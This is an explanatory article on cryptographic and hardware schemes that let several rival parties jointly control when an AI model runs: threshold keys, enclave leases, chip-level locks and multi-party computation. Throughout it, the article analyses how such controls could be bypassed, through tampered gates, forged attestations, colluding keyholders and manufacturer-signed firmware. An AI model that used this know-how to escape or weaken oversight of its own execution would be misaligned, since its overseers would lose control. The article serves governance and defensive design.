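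The finished signature looks exactly like one from a single signer, so the gate can't determine which four keyholders approved. Li et al. distinguish private threshold signatures, which conceal the signers, from accountable ones, which let a designated tracer identify them. Secrecy could protect a keyholder from retaliation, but it would also let a government approve a dangerous run and later deny having done so.

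| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature | Reassembled key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the whole secret | There is no common secret | Nobody, unless somebody dealt out the shares | The machine that rebuilds it |
| What the gate checks | Four signatures against five public keys | One signature against one public key | One signature, or whether the weights decrypt |
| Whether the gate knows who approved | Yes | Not with FROST | Only if it also reads the shares |
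| What changes when a keyholder joins | The gate's list of public keys | The shares | The shares |

Separate signatures seem better for five keyholders. Checking four signatures instead of one takes almost no extra computation, everyone can see who approved, and a gate can directly apply a rule such as "any four, including the inspectorate". A threshold signature makes more sense when the public key sits in a chip that nobody can update, because the keyholders can change without changing the public key.

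### Creating a key without a dealer

In the example, whoever chose the number 11 and calculated the five shares knows the whole key and could approve leases alone. Cryptographers call this party the dealer. If Alpha is the dealer, the other four have to trust it to delete the key.

Connolly and colleagues describe setup with a trusted dealer in an appendix. The alternative they name is distributed key generation, in which the parties create the key together. In a basic version, each keyholder draws a secret number and a random cubic, then sends every other keyholder one point on that cubic. Each then adds up the five values it holds, one from every cubic, to get its share. The key is the sum of the five secret numbers. If these are 2, 9, 14, 5 and 15, the sum is 45, which is 11 modulo 17, but nobody has to calculate it. Even if three keyholders pool everything they know, they can't work out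 the key or the other two keyholders' secret numbers.

A dishonest participant can ruin this by sending points that don't lie on one cubic. The fault might go unnoticed for months, until some groups of four can't produce a valid signature. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this by having each keyholder publish commitments to the coefficients of its cubic, which let every recipient check its own point without learning the rest.

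Generating a key jointly doesn't help if Alpha kept a complete copy of the model from before the five encrypted it.

### Refreshing, replacing and losing shares

If the shares never change, a thief who steals one a year has the key after four years. Shamir points out that the keyholders can change all the shares without changing the secret, by switching to a new cubic that crosses the vertical axis at the same height.

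They can do this by adding a cubic that is zero at *x* = 0. With 2*x* + 3*x*² + *x*³, the five shares change from 3, 11, 7, 14 and 4 to 9, 1, 16, 15 and 10. The new shares still give 11, since 4·9 − 6·1 + 4·16 − 15 = 79, which is 11 modulo 17. But a thief who combines Alpha's and Beta's old shares with the two governments' new ones gets 12 instead. With a monthly refresh, a thief has to steal four shares in the same month. Each keyholder can contribute its own random cubic, as in joint key generation, to avoid creating a new dealer.

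Refreshing the shares may not be enough to remove a keyholder. Critch and Krueger argue that only highly secure and trustworthy institutions should have access to a shutdown mechanism, and that this access should probably be revocable if anyone suspects abuse or a security breach. Suppose the keyholders replace the inspectorate and refresh the shares. The old inspectorate's share doesn't fit the new cubic, but it still fits the old one, and the key hasn't changed. If three other keyholders kept their old shares, they and the old inspectorate can still sign valid leases. Shamir counts a share as deleted only when its holder has made it inaccessible even to itself, and the other parties can't easily confirm that.

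Creating a new key is safer, because the gate can stop accepting the old public key. But whoever can tell the gate which public key to accept controls the system. The parties could require all the remaining keyholders to sign any new public key before the gate accepts it, the same rule as for declaring a keyholder dead. If each keyholder signs with a separate key, the gate deletes the removed keyholder's public key from its list, and the others keep theirs. Revocation is weakest when the split key decrypts the weights. The parties can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but anyone who saved the old encrypted file can still open it with the old key.

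A keyholder that loses its share can't help to approve a lease. Shamir recommends making the number of shares one less than twice the number needed to recover the key. With five keyholders, that means requiring three shares, which would survive the loss of two shares and resist the theft of two. Requiring four would resist the theft of three but survive the loss of only one, so the keyholders would have more reason to back up their shares, and each backup could also be stolen.

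If only one share is missing, the other four keyholders can recalculate it. The inspectorate's share is 4·14 − 6·7 + 4·11 − 3 = 55, which is 4 modulo 17. Nobody should do this sum in one place, because whoever sees all four shares learns the key. Instead, each of the four can split its own term into random pieces that add up to it and send one to each of the others. Each then adds up the pieces it holds and sends only the total to the inspectorate, which adds the four totals together. Because any four keyholders can work out the fifth's share, the use of a share doesn't prove that its holder used it. Four keyholders can't work out the fifth's key in this way if each has a separate signing key.

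### Tracing a leaked share

Three keyholders can't use the key by themselves, but they could sell a program that contains their shares and outputs the key once the buyer supplies a fourth share. Researchers call such a program a reconstruction box, and with ordinary secret sharing nobody can tell whose shares are in it. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) credits Goyal, Song and Srinivasan with introducing traceable secret sharing in 2021 to deter such sales, and Boneh, Partap and Rotem with making it practical in 2024.

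The five shares illustrate how an investigator might trace a simple box. If the box accepts a share from Beta's government, the investigator can submit two made-up shares, the second larger by 1, and compare the outputs. The difference depends on the multipliers, which depend on whose shares are inside the box.

| Shares in the box | Change in output (modulo 17) |
|---|---|
| Alpha, Beta, Alpha's government | 16 |
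| Alpha, Beta, inspectorate | 13 |
| Alpha, Alpha's government, inspectorate | 5 |
| Beta, Alpha's government, inspectorate | 15 |

A careful seller would build a box that is harder to trace. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between tracing leaks and letting everyone verify that the dealer distributed the shares correctly. The public records that make shares verifiable also let a box recognise and reject the investigator's fake ones. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes, and proposes stronger definitions and new schemes that meet them. Since the definitions are still changing, keyholders should probably not yet rely on tracing as a deterrent.

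The parties also have to decide who investigates. Earlier schemes depend on a designated tracer with a private key, but in the example any keyholder chosen as tracer could also be a suspect. Dey and colleagues replace the tracer with a threshold number of parties who trace the leak together. Anyone can verify the result, and the parties can't frame an innocent shareholder. This suits rivals better, though it may fail if several keyholders leak their shares. If tracing also takes four of the five keyholders and three of them sold their shares, at least two of the sellers would have to help trace their own leak.

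Traceable Contributory Secret Sharing is a proposal to apply these ideas to AI models. According to *TCSS*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, several organisations would jointly create a model's decryption key without a dealer, and anyone could check the evidence against a leaker. The summary presents the scheme as practical for businesses, but a vendor's claim is weak evidence of that.

Tracing also works only after someone finds the box, and by then a buyer may have decrypted the model. If a fourth keyholder secretly joins the other three, they have enough shares to decrypt the model themselves and don't need to sell a box that someone could find.

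### Multi-party approval inside AI companies

AI companies already require more than one person's approval for access to model weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, from July 2023, recommended a system in which nobody has permanent access to critical infrastructure. Employees would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls, and later wrote that it had kept improving the safeguards.

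In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic explains that access expires automatically and that a colleague must approve high-privilege requests, so that an attacker who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights. Engineers must cryptographically sign their changes to sensitive code, and some changes need additional reviews. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Outside partners that host the models must have equivalent protections, including approval controls for deployments.

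OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. To protect unreleased weights, OpenAI lists encryption, monitoring and access controls such as "multi-party approval" and detailed logging. It doesn't specify who approves access or how many people must approve it.

In all these cases the approvers share an employer. Two-party approval protects Anthropic against a stolen account or an employee acting alone, but both approvers answer to the same management, which can instruct them, replace them or change the rule. For shared control, the whole company therefore counts as one keyholder. OpenAI is explicit about this role in OpenAI for Countries, its partnerships with national governments. It states that no person or organisation will gain access to its models without its direct approval, so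 a partner government can't grant access by itself.

The protection is partial even against insiders. Anthropic put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3. They include anyone who has access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, and so they include the people who would use the approval process. Anthropic also listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls as continuing work. These controls mostly govern who can reach the weights. They don't make the model stop when approvals run out, which a lease between rivals would have to do.

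The companies' experience suggests that time-limited access with a second person's approval can work in daily operations. It would be shared control only if at least some of the approvers worked for someone else and the company could not overrule them.

### Why signatures are not enough

The signature requirement constrains Alpha only if Alpha can't replace the gate that checks the signatures. The keyholders could require four signatures for any change to the gate's code, but other code would have to check those signatures, and an administrator at Alpha could replace that code too.

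Encrypting the weights protects them only until four keyholders approve a genuine lease. A tampered gate can then save a decrypted copy for later use.

Signatures give the other keyholders evidence of unapproved use. If an inspector finds the model running on Saturday and the last approval expired at noon on Friday, Alpha can't claim it had permission, because it can't forge the missing signatures. But the inspector first has to discover that the model is running, and the evidence doesn't switch it off. To block unapproved use, the signature check has to run in equipment that Alpha can't alter even when it owns the building, such as a secure enclave or a locked chip.

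## Hardware that runs a model only with several parties' permission

Either a secure enclave or a lock in the AI chip itself could keep the signature check out of Alpha's reach. The enclave protects a single model, whose weights can be read only inside it and only after enough keyholders agree. The chip lock prevents any large computation without permission. Companies already sell most of the parts for the enclave, but a chip lock shared by several parties is still a proposal.

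### From encrypted weights to a running model

Suppose the five keyholders have encrypted the model's weights and split the decryption key so that any four of them can recover it. The encrypted file sits in Alpha's data centre. A run then goes as follows:

1. Alpha starts the enclave on its server. As the enclave's code loads, the processor computes a hash of it, which engineers call a measurement.
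2. Each keyholder sends the enclave a random one-time number. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, and the processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, the one-time number and the temporary public key. This signed statement of what the hardware is and what code it is running is called an attestation.
3. Each keyholder checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches code it has reviewed, and that the number is the one it just sent. The last check prevents Alpha from replaying an old statement.
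4. Keyholders that approve the lease encrypt their key shares with the temporary public key. The shares travel over Alpha's network, but only the enclave can open them.
5. Once it has four shares, the enclave rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.
6. Before the lease ends, the enclave requests a renewal. If four signed approvals don't arrive in time, it stops the model and erases both the key and the readable weights. Restarting takes four shares again.

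Like Shamir's cheque-signing machine, the enclave holds the whole key, but attestation lets each keyholder check for altered code before handing over its share.

Chip makers already document a version of this arrangement for a single model provider. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider encrypts the model, signs the software that will run it and sets the conditions for releasing the key, while the data centre's operator sets up the machine. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for fresh evidence about the processor, the GPU (the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic), the software and the firmware (the low-level code that runs a device). If any of this evidence fails to match the provider's conditions, the key is not released.

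After step 5, the model stops only because the enclave's code stops it, so the keyholders depend on how well they reviewed that code. If the code released the weights correctly but never checked the lease, the model would run until someone cut the power.

A cluster of 1,000 servers that each restart once a year has almost three restarts a day, too many for the keyholders' representatives to approve by hand. They would probably approve a lease themselves and let automatic services release their shares to each machine that passes the check. An attacker who took over four of these services could then start the model without any person's approval.

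### AIGovTool and its single custodian

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes AIGovTool, a small working example in which one party has control. Mithril, a security company, built it with the institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI. A "custodian" owns a valuable model that a "borrower" wants to run on its own premises, but the custodian doesn't trust the borrower with the weights.

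The custodian ships the borrower a server with an Intel enclave, which starts without a model inside. The enclave contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation. If the attestation passes, the custodian sends the model over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The custodian also sets a query budget. Before each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has budget left, and only the custodian can add more. To switch the model off, the custodian shuts down its server, after which the enclave rejects every query.

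AIGovTool therefore stops by default, with a lease that lasts for one query. The borrower can't use the model without the custodian, but the custodian has a complete copy and can run it elsewhere without asking anyone. The project was a proof of concept, demonstrated on an ordinary server processor with COVIDNet, a medical model far smaller than a frontier system. Mithril Security no longer maintains the underlying software and has moved to a successor that supports GPUs.

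Five custodians would have to store the model encrypted and send key shares, so that none had a complete copy. Each would have to review the enclave's code and check the attestation for itself. Rivals would have little reason to accept a server that one of them had shipped.

Asking five servers for permission before every query would slow the model down, since each query would have to wait for the fourth approval. The custodians could approve a million queries at a time, but then a refusal would take effect only when the batch ran out.

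Closing one custodian's server would no longer stop the model, which makes it more reliable as well as harder to switch off. Suppose each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. With one custodian, the model is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. If any four of five custodians are enough to run it, it is unavailable only when at least two servers are down at once, or about 9 hours a year. If all five must answer, it is unavailable for about 430 hours, or 18 days. Splitting control therefore need not make the model much less reliable, provided that it can run with one custodian absent.

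### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside enclaves, released an open standard for the same situation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that customers increasingly want to run frontier models on infrastructure they control, sometimes in their own country. Once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract.

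Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the standard in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence needed to unlock them. The model's builder and a custodian both sign it. The custodian here is whoever operates the key-release service, whereas in AIGovTool it is the model's owner. A key broker program checks the attestation against the manifest and, if they match, seals the key so that only the enclave that sent the attestation can open it.

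The standard also includes a lease, which the enclave must renew on a schedule. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Two parties have to sign the policy, but a single broker releases the key, so whoever configures that broker can choose which manifest it trusts. Each of the five keyholders would need its own broker, with one share of the key and the same approved manifest.

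In Siddique's demonstration, the broker releases the key to software with an approved measurement and refuses it to a modified version. The attestations are synthetic, however, and the key is a placeholder that unlocks no model. All 91 checks in the standard's public test suite pass, but they also use made-up hardware certificates and skip the GPU's signatures, so they test the protocol's logic rather than the security of any machine. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. Siddique says the test run is a self-test, not an independent certification.

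He also acknowledges other limits. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so an approved program that can export the weights can still do so inside the enclave. A program's record of "key wiped" also doesn't prove that the key has gone from the machine's memory. This second gap matters more for shared control than for a software licence, because a key left in memory could remain usable after the keyholders refuse permission.

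According to Help Net Security, a valid signature could have come from the genuine hardware or from an attacker who extracted its key. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some enclaves. Alpha has that access every day, so an enclave in Alpha's building protects the other keyholders better against Alpha's administrators than against Alpha as a whole.

### A start switch in the chip

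If Alpha kept a complete copy of the model after training, an enclave has no effect on that copy. To stop Alpha from using it, the other keyholders would have to control the chips it runs on.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than weights or code. A chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another, a large cluster is hard to hide, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. One of the paper's proposals is to distribute the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, using chips that process a workload only if every party has signed it. The chip would contain the parties' public keys, so deleting a check from Alpha's software would not remove the need for their signatures.

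The same hardware could apply a four-of-five rule by accepting a threshold signature.

The hard part is recognising the workload, because a chip receives a long series of small calculations, none of which can be identified on its own as part of a frontier training run. Alpha could divide a large run into pieces that each look too small to need permission. To prevent this, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a trusted processor beside each chip keep a running count of the computation behind every intermediate result and pass the count on with the result. By adding up these counts, the processors could work out how much computation had gone into the whole model and block the step that would exceed the limit.

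That works for training, which takes an enormous amount of computation in total. Running a finished model takes far less at a time, so a lock that only large training runs trigger would leave Alpha free to use the copy it already has. Controlling execution would also require chips that block models they don't recognise, or that can't work together in large groups without permission.

Sastry and colleagues present the mechanism as an illustration and disagree about which of their proposals would be desirable. They worry, among other things, that power could become concentrated in whoever controls the chips and that better algorithms could reduce the hardware a dangerous model needs. They would exempt small-scale computing.

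### Who may change the rules on a chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed addition to AI chips that would enforce rules such as requiring several parties' permission to run a model, and would let the parties update those rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts. A "guarantee processor" can inspect, encrypt or block anything that enters or leaves the AI chip, and a sealed enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys, and it could also blow thousands of microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

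The guarantee processor could keep Alpha from ever having a readable copy of the weights by encrypting them before they leave the chip, so that only certain other chips can decrypt them. It could also require several states' approval for a large training run.

Whoever can change the processor's rules controls all of this. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that should be, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. In the 2024 design, every firmware update needs signatures from *k* of *n* authorised parties. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that different kinds of update could need different approvals, and that an update could change the rules for accepting later ones.

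This last option is risky for a minority. If any four of the five keyholders can approve an update, they can approve one that removes the inspectorate or lowers the run threshold to three. The parties could let four approve a security patch but require all five to change the thresholds or the list of keyholders. The chip would then have to distinguish the two kinds of update, for instance by storing the thresholds in a part of memory that an ordinary patch can't alter.

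The designers also suggest that a chip should stop working unless it receives an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. If four of the five keyholders must sign each update, any two can stop every chip by refusing, though it may take three months. Changing the interval also requires an update with four signatures, so two objectors can't shorten it to stop the chips sooner. The keyholders therefore have to agree on a short enough interval before anyone has a reason to object.

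A coalition could also abuse mandatory updates by threatening to disable chips unless their owners accept ever tighter rules. Petrie and colleagues propose in their 2024 report that owners could always return their chips to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. This would weaken the five keyholders' power to stop the shared model. If two refused to sign the next update, Alpha could fall back on the basic rules and keep running any model that fits within the permitted number of chips. The limit would therefore have to be too low to run the shared model.

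The same hardware could even be used to prevent a party from stopping a model. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a leading AI state could reassure a rival by giving it "irrevocable private black box access" to a model on the rival's own chips. The rival could use the model but not copy it, and the leading state couldn't cut off its access. That might make a race less tense, but neither side could then halt the other's use if the model proved dangerous.

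### Licences that count computation

A simpler method, offline licensing, would limit how much computation a chip can do. The parties sign a licence for a particular chip and a fixed amount of computation, and the owner loads it onto the chip. The chip subtracts each operation from that amount and stops at zero unless it has received another licence. The owner can transfer the licence on a storage device, so the chip never needs an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats offline licensing as worth pursuing alongside flexHEGs, which it calls conceptual.

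Counting operations also avoids the need for a trustworthy clock, but nobody knows exactly when a licence will run out. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second can do about 6 × 10^20 in a week. If the parties license that many operations and Alpha runs the chip at 40% of full speed, the licence lasts two and a half weeks. Alpha could also license more chips than it needs and leave some idle as a reserve in case two keyholders refuse to renew. Licensing fewer operations at a time limits the reserve but requires more frequent renewals. A licence worth one hour at full speed would need at least 168 renewals a week for every chip kept fully busy.

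A computation licence doesn't identify the model either. Alpha could use its licensed computation to run a more dangerous system, and a refusal would stop everything else the chips do. An enclave lease suits a dispute about one model better, while a computation licence is better if the parties distrust everything Alpha might run.

Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to modify the firmware of existing chips so that each chip needs a licence, renewed occasionally by its manufacturer or a regulator. Renewal could depend on evidence that the owner had followed the rules during the previous licence period. Changing the firmware would be much faster than designing a new chip, but it relies on the protections the existing chip already has, and firmware checks are not fully resistant to physical attack.

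### What exists in 2026

| Mechanism | Stage | What shared control would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a key to an enclave after attestation | In commercial use | Several keyholders in place of one provider |
| AIGovTool | Proof of concept | More custodians, and chips that can run a frontier model |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | A split key and independent tests |
| Licences in the firmware of existing chips | Proposal | The chip maker's cooperation |
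| FlexHEG | Proposal, with a partial prototype | A secure enclosure for powerful AI chips |
| Multiparty start switch | Proposal | Chips that can recognise and block a workload |

Running a model in an enclave slows it down, though perhaps not by much. Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and the loss shrank as the inputs and batches grew. Frontier models are harder to protect because they run across many GPUs, and the data has to stay encrypted as it moves between them. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that GPU enclaves did not yet support this, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

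The enclosure is a bigger engineering problem for flexHEGs. Companies have sealed small security chips in tamper-detecting enclosures for more than twenty years, but these chips give off little heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a 700-watt AI chip cooled through two centimetres of solid copper would run about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. They consider this kind of problem solvable, but are less sure whether even the best enclosures could keep out a determined state. Their prototype, built from standard components for under $5,000 a unit, was not designed to meet the full security requirements.

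Even with a finished design, locked chips would take years to replace those already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a lock to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer had begun in October 2026, locked chips would replace the older ones in frontier development between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting existing chips, perhaps by replacing the network card they use to exchange data, could be quicker, but an owner may find an added part easier to disconnect. The estimate also covers only chips for developing frontier models, and Alpha could still run a copy of an existing model on older chips.

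U.S. lawmakers have so far pursued a more modest aim. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, called for export-controlled AI chips to verify their location so that the government could detect smuggling. The chips wouldn't need anyone's permission to run a model, but manufacturers would have to build and maintain a security feature that serves a government rather than the buyer. Chips that run a model only with several parties' permission would require the same kind of commitment from manufacturers.

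Manufacturers object to going further. In August 2025, David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, publicly argued that chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could also exploit a hidden control built for a government. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to object, since China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

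A four-of-five rule answers part of this objection, because a thief who steals one keyholder's key can't shut anything down. Anyone can inspect the flexHEG design, which also keeps the tamper detector separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the self-destruct mechanism remotely. But a flaw in the lock's code could still affect every chip that carries it, however many signatures the rules require.

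### The chip maker and the firmware signer hold keys too

In each of these designs, some company outside the agreement can undo the voting rule. With an enclave, the keyholders trust an attestation because its signature traces back to the chip maker. If the maker certified a fake enclave for Alpha, the other keyholders' checks would pass. They would approve what looked like an ordinary lease, and their shares would go to a machine that saved the weights, so Alpha could then run the model alone.

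Adding a second chip maker makes this worse. A typical system uses a processor from one company and a GPU from another, and both handle the readable weights. A forged attestation for either chip is enough, so the companies wouldn't need to conspire.

The manufacturer has even more direct power over a lock in the chip. Many devices have Secure Boot, which, as Petrie and Aarne explain, allows only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This prevents Alpha from installing firmware without the lock, but the manufacturer can still sign such firmware for Alpha, whatever the keyholders have decided. If the chips need a new update every three months and accept only the manufacturer's signature, the manufacturer can also shut them all down by itself by declining to sign, although the agreed stop threshold is two.

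An unlisted keyholder of this kind also gives more power to whichever government can give it orders. Suppose the chip maker is in Alpha's country. Alpha and its government hold only two of the five approvals, and running the model is supposed to take four. But if the government can compel the maker to sign new firmware in secret, Alpha and its government can remove the lock and run the model on their own. Beta and its government would be unwise to accept four-of-five control under those conditions.

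The parties can reduce the maker's power by requiring both the maker and four of the keyholders to sign any firmware. Neither side could then change the lock alone, though the maker could still refuse to sign. The parties can also publish a list of approved firmware and reject any attestation that names another version. This catches a maker that issues unapproved firmware, but not one that forges the attestation.

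Auditing the hardware is the remaining safeguard. FlexHEG's designers favour a separate, open-source guarantee processor partly because outsiders could inspect it more easily than circuits inside a proprietary chip. They would also monitor the supply chain, for example with random inspections, to check that the finished devices match the published design. If a different company built the guarantee processor, the parties would depend less on the AI chip's maker, but they would have to trust the second company too. The parties should count the firms they choose as keyholders when deciding how many approvals are enough.

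## Computing with a model that no single party can read

An enclave or a locked chip handles readable weights while the model runs, so the keyholders have to trust its manufacturer. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by computing on shares of the weights, and homomorphic encryption does so by computing on encrypted weights. With either method, each keyholder has to trust mainly its own equipment, but running a language model of modest size is still thousands of times slower than with ordinary computation.

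### Adding and multiplying on shares

A forward pass consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so the keyholders need a way to do both on numbers that none of them can see. Suppose that only Alpha and Beta take part, and that the model has to multiply a weight *w* of 4 by an input *x* of 3. The arithmetic is modulo 17, as with Shamir's shares, and each number is the sum of two random-looking shares. For *x*, Alpha holds 9 and Beta holds 11, which add up to 20, or 3 modulo 17. For *w*, Alpha holds 12 and Beta holds 9, which add up to 21, or 4 modulo 17.

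Alpha and Beta can add *x* and *w* without communicating. Alpha adds its two shares and gets 21, which is 4 modulo 17. Beta adds its own and gets 20, which is 3 modulo 17. Their results add up to 7, which is *x* + *w*, and neither has learned anything about the other's shares.

Multiplication is harder, because (9 + 11) × (12 + 9) includes products of one party's share with the other's, which neither can calculate alone. The usual solution is a triple of random numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, with *c* = *a* × *b*, that somebody prepared and shared out beforehand. Suppose the triple is (2, 5, 10). Each party subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x* and publishes the result, and the two results add up to *x* − *a* = 1. They do the same with *w* and *b* and get −1. Since *x* is *a* + 1 and *w* is *b* − 1, the product is:

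*x* × *w* = *c* + 1·*b* + (−1)·*a* + 1·(−1) = 10 + 1·5 + (−1)·2 + 1·(−1) = 12

Both parties know the opened values, 1 and −1, so each can apply the formula to its own shares of *a*, *b* and *c*. Only Alpha adds the last term, so that it counts once.

| Number | Alpha's share | Beta's share | Total (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| *w* | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| *a* | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| *b* | 16 | 6 | 5 |
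| *c* | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| *x* − *a* (opened) | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| *w* − *b* (opened) | 13 | 3 | 16, which is −1 |
| *x* × *w* | 13 | 16 | 12 |

The opened values reveal nothing, because *a* and *b* are random and each could be any number. The parties can use a triple only once, because hiding two values with the same random number reveals the difference between them (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026, *FuseFSS*).

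The dealer who prepares the triples is in effect another keyholder, though not listed as one. The dealer knows that *a* is 2, so if either party reveals that *x* − *a* is 1, the dealer can work out *x*. With one party's help, the dealer could collect all the opened values and read the whole model. The dealer could also stop the model by supplying no more triples. The keyholders can avoid relying on a dealer by creating the triples jointly, but this takes more computation and communication.

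Many published systems save work by making the weights public and hiding only the user's data. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains that each of the two servers can then multiply by the weights without contacting the other. Shared control can't use this shortcut because it depends on keeping the weights hidden.

### A keyholder stops the model by leaving

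If all five keyholders hold shares that add up to the weights, as Alpha and Beta do in the example, the model stops as soon as one of them leaves, even in the middle of a forward pass, because the others can't open the next pair of values. Nobody has to erase a key or wait for a lease to end. Each keyholder would run a server that takes part automatically for as long as the keyholder approves. Each share is at least as large as the weight it hides, so even the inspectorate would need enough hardware for a model-sized computation.

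This arrangement needs all five keyholders to take part, so one broken server stops the model just as a refusal would. If the keyholders use Shamir's shares instead, any four of them can run it. Four points on a cubic polynomial are enough to open a value, so if the triples are shared in the same way, four keyholders can continue without the fifth. The software must be able to carry on after a keyholder drops out, and there must be a stock of triples or a way for the remaining four to make more.

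Another family of protocols multiplies Shamir's shares directly, which doesn't work when four of five keyholders are needed to recover a secret. That threshold requires cubics, and the product of two cubics has degree six, so it takes seven points to determine. Five keyholders can multiply this way only if they use parabolas, but then any three of them could collude to recover the weights.

Collusion is the main weakness of every version. A group that can compute anything from the shares can also compute the weights. Four keyholders could pool their shares once, without the fifth noticing, and each would then have a complete copy they could run even if the others refused. Martic and colleagues likewise say that the guarantees of multi-party computation hold only as long as the parties don't collude. Requiring all five shares makes collusion harder, but losing one share would then destroy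 the model.

A keyholder can also do harm by sending false numbers. If Beta adds 1 to its part of *x* − *a*, both parties use 2 instead of 1 and calculate 10 + 2·5 + (−1)·2 + 2·(−1) = 16 instead of 12. Many of the fastest systems assume that the parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. That seems a poor assumption about rivals, since a keyholder might prefer quietly spoiling the model's answers to publicly refusing a lease.

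The parties can detect false numbers by attaching a secret authentication tag to every share, but they must also compute on the tags. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reports that a query to LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, takes 3.51 times as long with three independent checks as in the semi-honest version. The authenticated matrix multiplications alone take 52 seconds. When a check fails, the protocol aborts, so a single cheater can still stop the model unless the other parties can identify the cheater and continue without it.

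### Why conversation takes longer than arithmetic

Between its multiplications, a language model applies functions that aren't sums or products. One common function replaces every negative number with zero. To apply it, the parties have to use a number's sign in the computation without learning it, and neither party's share shows the sign. They can convert their shares into shares of the number's binary digits and work through those, but many of the steps require another exchange of messages.

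Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, compared several methods on BERT-Base, an older language model with only 110 million weights. They ran the two parties on one machine and estimated the network delays from the number and size of the messages. With a 128-token input (a token is a word or piece of a word), the digit-by-digit method took about 5 seconds on a fast local network and 182 seconds on a connection with the same bandwidth but a 70-millisecond round trip. The difference corresponds to about 2,500 round trips, which extra bandwidth can't shorten.

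They consider the long-distance figures more realistic, because it is hard to guarantee that parties in the same place, perhaps renting from the same provider, won't collude. The five keyholders would face the same choice between slow servers in separate countries and fast ones in a building under someone's control.

Function secret sharing, the method in *FuseFSS*, reduces the number of messages. A dealer prepares a pair of keys for each non-linear step, which lets each party evaluate its part of the function mostly alone. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, this cut the 182 seconds to 33, but the keys are large and can be used only once. To process 128 tokens with GPT-Neo, a small open language model, Ma and colleagues needed 65.7 GB of keys, 3.9 GB of network traffic and 5.1 seconds. They assume semi-honest servers, a dealer and, for the most part, public weights. Even in the earlier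 system they improved on, non-linear and related steps took 56% of the running time on BERT-Base.

Processing many requests together spreads the delay among them. Huang and colleagues found that, over a fast long-distance connection, processing 128 requests at a time raised throughput on BERT-Base 51-fold. This would help a service with many users, but it doesn't speed up a single answer, because a language model has to produce each token before it can calculate the next.

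Adding keyholders slows the system further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four made one small neural network 2.2 times slower and another 3.9 times slower, not counting network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests much larger groups, of 11 to 63 parties, and packs several values into each set of shares to reduce the work.

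### Encrypted weights and a shared decryption key

Homomorphic encryption needs far less communication but far more computation. A toy scheme for single binary digits shows how a machine can calculate with numbers it can't read. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a 1, the user adds to it a small random even number and a random multiple of the key, for example 1 + 6 + 5·101 = 512. Another encryption of 1 is 1 + 4 + 4·101 = 409. To decrypt, the user divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0.

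A machine without the key can multiply the two encrypted numbers and get 209,408. Dividing that by the key leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, the correct result for 1 × 1.

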